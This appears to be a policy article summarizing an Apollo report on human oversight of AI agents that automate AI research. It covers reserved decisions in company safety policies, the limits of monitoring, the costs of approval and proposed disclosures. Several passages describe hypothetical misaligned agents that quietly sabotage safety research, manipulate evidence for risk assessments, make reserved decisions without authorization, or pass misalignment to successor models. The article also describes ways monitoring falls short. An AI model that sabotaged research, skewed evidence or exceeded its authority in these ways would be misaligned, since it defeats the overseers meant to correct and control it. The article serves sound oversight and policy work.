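Review can also come too late. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A large incident could overwhelm the reviewers. If it produced 5,000 flags and people still reviewed 50 a week, they would need almost two years to read them all. A company would presumably bring in more reviewers, but the new reviewers would need to understand what they were reading.

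### Which decisions the companies reserve

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives several decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. This describes version 3.4, which took effect in July and which Anthropic still listed as current in December.

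| Decision | What Anthropic's policy provides |
|---|---|
| Is a risk assessment good enough? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide |
| Should development or deployment go ahead after that assessment? | The same two people decide |
| Should a large training run start? | The policy doesn't name this separately, but the Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" development decisions |
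| Should the company relax its monitoring of agents? | The policy names no approver for this, but Anthropic must report noteworthy changes to the safeguards it has described |
| Which research problems should the company pursue? | The policy doesn't assign this decision |

The board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, usually learn of the first two decisions after the executives have made them. Both bodies must approve the risk assessment in advance if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks. The board can also change the policy after consulting the trust.

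The policy therefore specifies which people decide today, but it doesn't list decisions that an agent may never make. The most important omission is the decision to relax monitoring. Monitors are Anthropic's main check on tens of thousands of agents, so relaxing them is like raising an agent's spending limit, a decision the retailer reserves for a named person.

In the November 2026 amendment to its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic said it was considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more research. According to Pistillo and colleagues, it has not said which decisions.

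Pistillo and colleagues cite a 2024 OpenAI update on its safety practices as evidence that people at the company still make the go/no-go decisions. They also cite OpenAI's current framework, *Managing Frontier AI Risk*, published on November 18, 2026, as evidence that the company monitors its models in "most" deployment settings, not all. They conclude that it remains unclear which decisions any frontier company has committed to leave to people, however capable its agents become.

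Even where people keep the final decision, agents may supply most of the evidence for it. Anthropic warns in its policy that once AI can automate research, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment. It says assessors should then consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) already includes Claude's review of an assessment of misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Claude's review may catch mistakes, but it is a poor test of whether Claude can be trusted.

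Anthropic's policy also sets a threshold for automated research. Its models cross it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. For example, if a year's work normally made training nine times as effective, a doubled pace would make it 81 times as effective in the same time. Crossing the threshold calls for comprehensive logs of AI development, systematic tests of how Claude behaves and an outside review of the risk assessment, but it doesn't add to the decisions that people must authorize.

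That threshold may be close. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes an 11-week examination of Anthropic's research by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current speedup to AI. The speed estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. Anthropic said in its S-1 amendment that it might soon meet the policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI.

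### What human approval costs

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and people spend 10 of them making decisions. If agents do the other 90 hours of work ten times as fast, the project takes 19 hours, and decisions take up more than half of that. If agents also made the decisions ten times as fast, the project would take 10 hours. Pistillo and colleagues expect this effect to push companies toward complete handoff, because each step they automate makes the remaining human steps a larger share of the project's time. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for human input, though some of that waiting probably happened while people were asleep or after they had what they needed.

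A company can reserve some decisions for staff and leave the rest to agents. If people kept only the two hours of decisions that mattered most, the project would take 11.8 hours instead of 10. Delay is a good argument against having staff approve every experiment, but a weak argument against reserving a few decisions about training runs, deployment and monitoring for them.

Agents may also choose experiments better than people do. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested this on eight AI research problems, such as choosing data for training a model. They recruited 24 experts and gave each problem to at least two of them. The expert or the AI model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100, a chip for AI work. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared each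 model with the best expert attempt on each problem:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{chip-hours the expert needed to reach a score}}{\text{chip-hours the model needed to reach the same score}}$$

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3. At that rate, it would take about 17 hours to match what an expert achieved in 40. The size of this advantage is uncertain, because the multiplier's 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert per attempt. Since December 2025, the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. Their final scores, which aren't adjusted for how much computing they used, have doubled about every 15 months.

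The researchers had chosen problems in advance that gave quick, measurable results. Jaffe and Sherburn's definition of good research judgment includes choosing which problems to solve, but TasteVal doesn't test that. Its results support letting agents choose experiments within a problem that people have set, where a bad choice wastes some computing time and shows up in the next result.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar division in a project on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. A group of agents closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so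 a high score didn't settle whether the approach was worth pursuing.

In another study, Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour. It asked several models what they would have done next, and a separate Claude model compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. Anthropic picked moments when people had gone wrong, so the study shows that models are improving, but not that they usually choose better than researchers.

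### Why bad research directions are harder to catch

Suppose an agent recommends twenty experiments on making models faster and two on making them easier to monitor. A reviewer can check whether each experiment is well designed, but will find it much harder to tell whether the agent chose that balance because of the evidence or because of a goal nobody intended. The company will never see the results of the experiments it did not run. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an agent that slows down safety research by approving wasteful safety experiments.

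A misaligned agent could also have effects that outlast it. If it influences how a company trains or tests its next model, that model may be misaligned too, and may then help build the one after it. Pistillo and colleagues call this a misalignment cycle, in which each generation is more capable than the last. The cycle would be difficult to reverse because the company might have to discard several models and redo research it had thought was sound.

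The cycle is a hypothesis, and they don't report a completed example. METR's findings suggest that people still have time to set limits. Globaia reports that METR found AI was mostly speeding up human researchers and not yet making highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July 2026 models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The leading models' efficiency at choosing experiments is doubling every few months, so a company that waits for clear evidence of harm may have little time left to act on it.

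How much oversight a research agent needs also depends on the resources it can use. In October 2026 the research organization RAND published *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, by Gopal Sarma and colleagues. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the paper treats an agent's level of autonomy as one factor in how much oversight it needs. They also draw on the paper when they propose tracking an agent's resources, such as computing power and access to training runs and safety tests. An agent that makes code run faster on AI chips might work at AL4 with little risk to later models, but an agent at the same level that can change both how a model is trained and how the company tests it needs much closer oversight.

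Some leaders of AI companies want the biggest decision, how capable to make the next model, to depend on how well people can oversee it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Companies would adopt common limits on their models' capabilities, and each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. One suggested measure of capability is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. It doesn't reflect the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a limit based on loss alone could miss large improvements.

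Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight" (recursive self-improvement means AI building its own successors). But competition makes such promises hard to keep. Anthropic says in its policy that it can't commit by itself to all the safeguards it recommends for the industry, because less careful developers might then set the pace. It promises to delay a highly capable model if necessary, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

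### What Apollo wants companies to disclose

Outsiders can't tell from an average how much freedom agents have. If a company has 50 lines of research with 20 tasks each, and AI leads 260 of the 1,000 tasks, it could be leading about five tasks in every line or all 20 tasks in 13 lines. The company could truthfully report 26 percent either way, although in the second case agents would be doing nearly everything in those 13 lines. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report automation levels by type of task and to identify any line of research in which AI leads every task.

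They also propose that companies disclose how much computing power agents may allocate to experiments without approval. This is a sensible measure because almost every experiment needs computing, and Wheatley quotes Anthropic as saying that computing use is among the easiest parts of AI research to verify. The figure has to be a combined total for agents that can work together, because small individual allowances add up. If each of 30,000 agents could use ten chip-hours a day, together they could keep 12,500 chips running around the clock. The measure would still miss decisions that need little computing but have large effects, such as changing the test that determines whether a model is safe to deploy, so companies should also report agents' access to training runs and safety tests.

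Anthropic publishes figures on how it uses its computing for AI research. According to KSL, about 6 percent of that computing went to safety work in a sample week in July, and the share was 12 percent for research that AI carried out. The figures don't include whether a person or an agent decided how to use the computing.

A list of the decisions reserved for staff would probably be the easiest disclosure and the most useful one to start with. Companies could publish it without revealing how they train their models. Pistillo and colleagues suggest including decisions to start large training runs, deploy models inside or outside the company, reduce oversight of agents, choose which version of a model to develop further, and pause or retire a model. The list needs definitions, since "large training run" means little unless the company states a size and counts related runs together.

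A list of who makes which decisions shows only formal authority. The policy analysts in Anthropic's study chose the answer their agent favored 86 percent of the time, and executives might likewise go along with an agent's proposal to deploy a model. Pistillo and colleagues therefore suggest testing the people who approve reserved decisions by planting flawed proposals, and having companies report how many they reject. There are so few of these decisions each year that the tests could do little more than identify an approver who rejects none of the flawed proposals.

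Finally, they want companies to describe every case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway. These accounts could show which control failed, but a company can report only the breaches it notices, so a report of no breaches might mean that agents kept to the limits or that the monitoring was poor. Such a report would be uninformative from a company with no list of reserved decisions, because its agents would have no written limit to break.

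Apollo has an interest in these proposals, since it tests AI companies' monitors and the report recommends independent checks. But METR's experience suggests that voluntary disclosure has limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. According to Pistillo and colleagues, a planned check of how much computing power went to safety was also dropped from the assessment partway through.

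Anthropic's reason for the redactions may be legitimate, because publishing details that speed up its rivals could make the problem worse. Pistillo and colleagues would therefore let companies give sensitive figures to the government in confidence, using a common standard, and have government or independent assessors check them. Competitors would not see the details, but the public would have to rely on the assessors' judgment.
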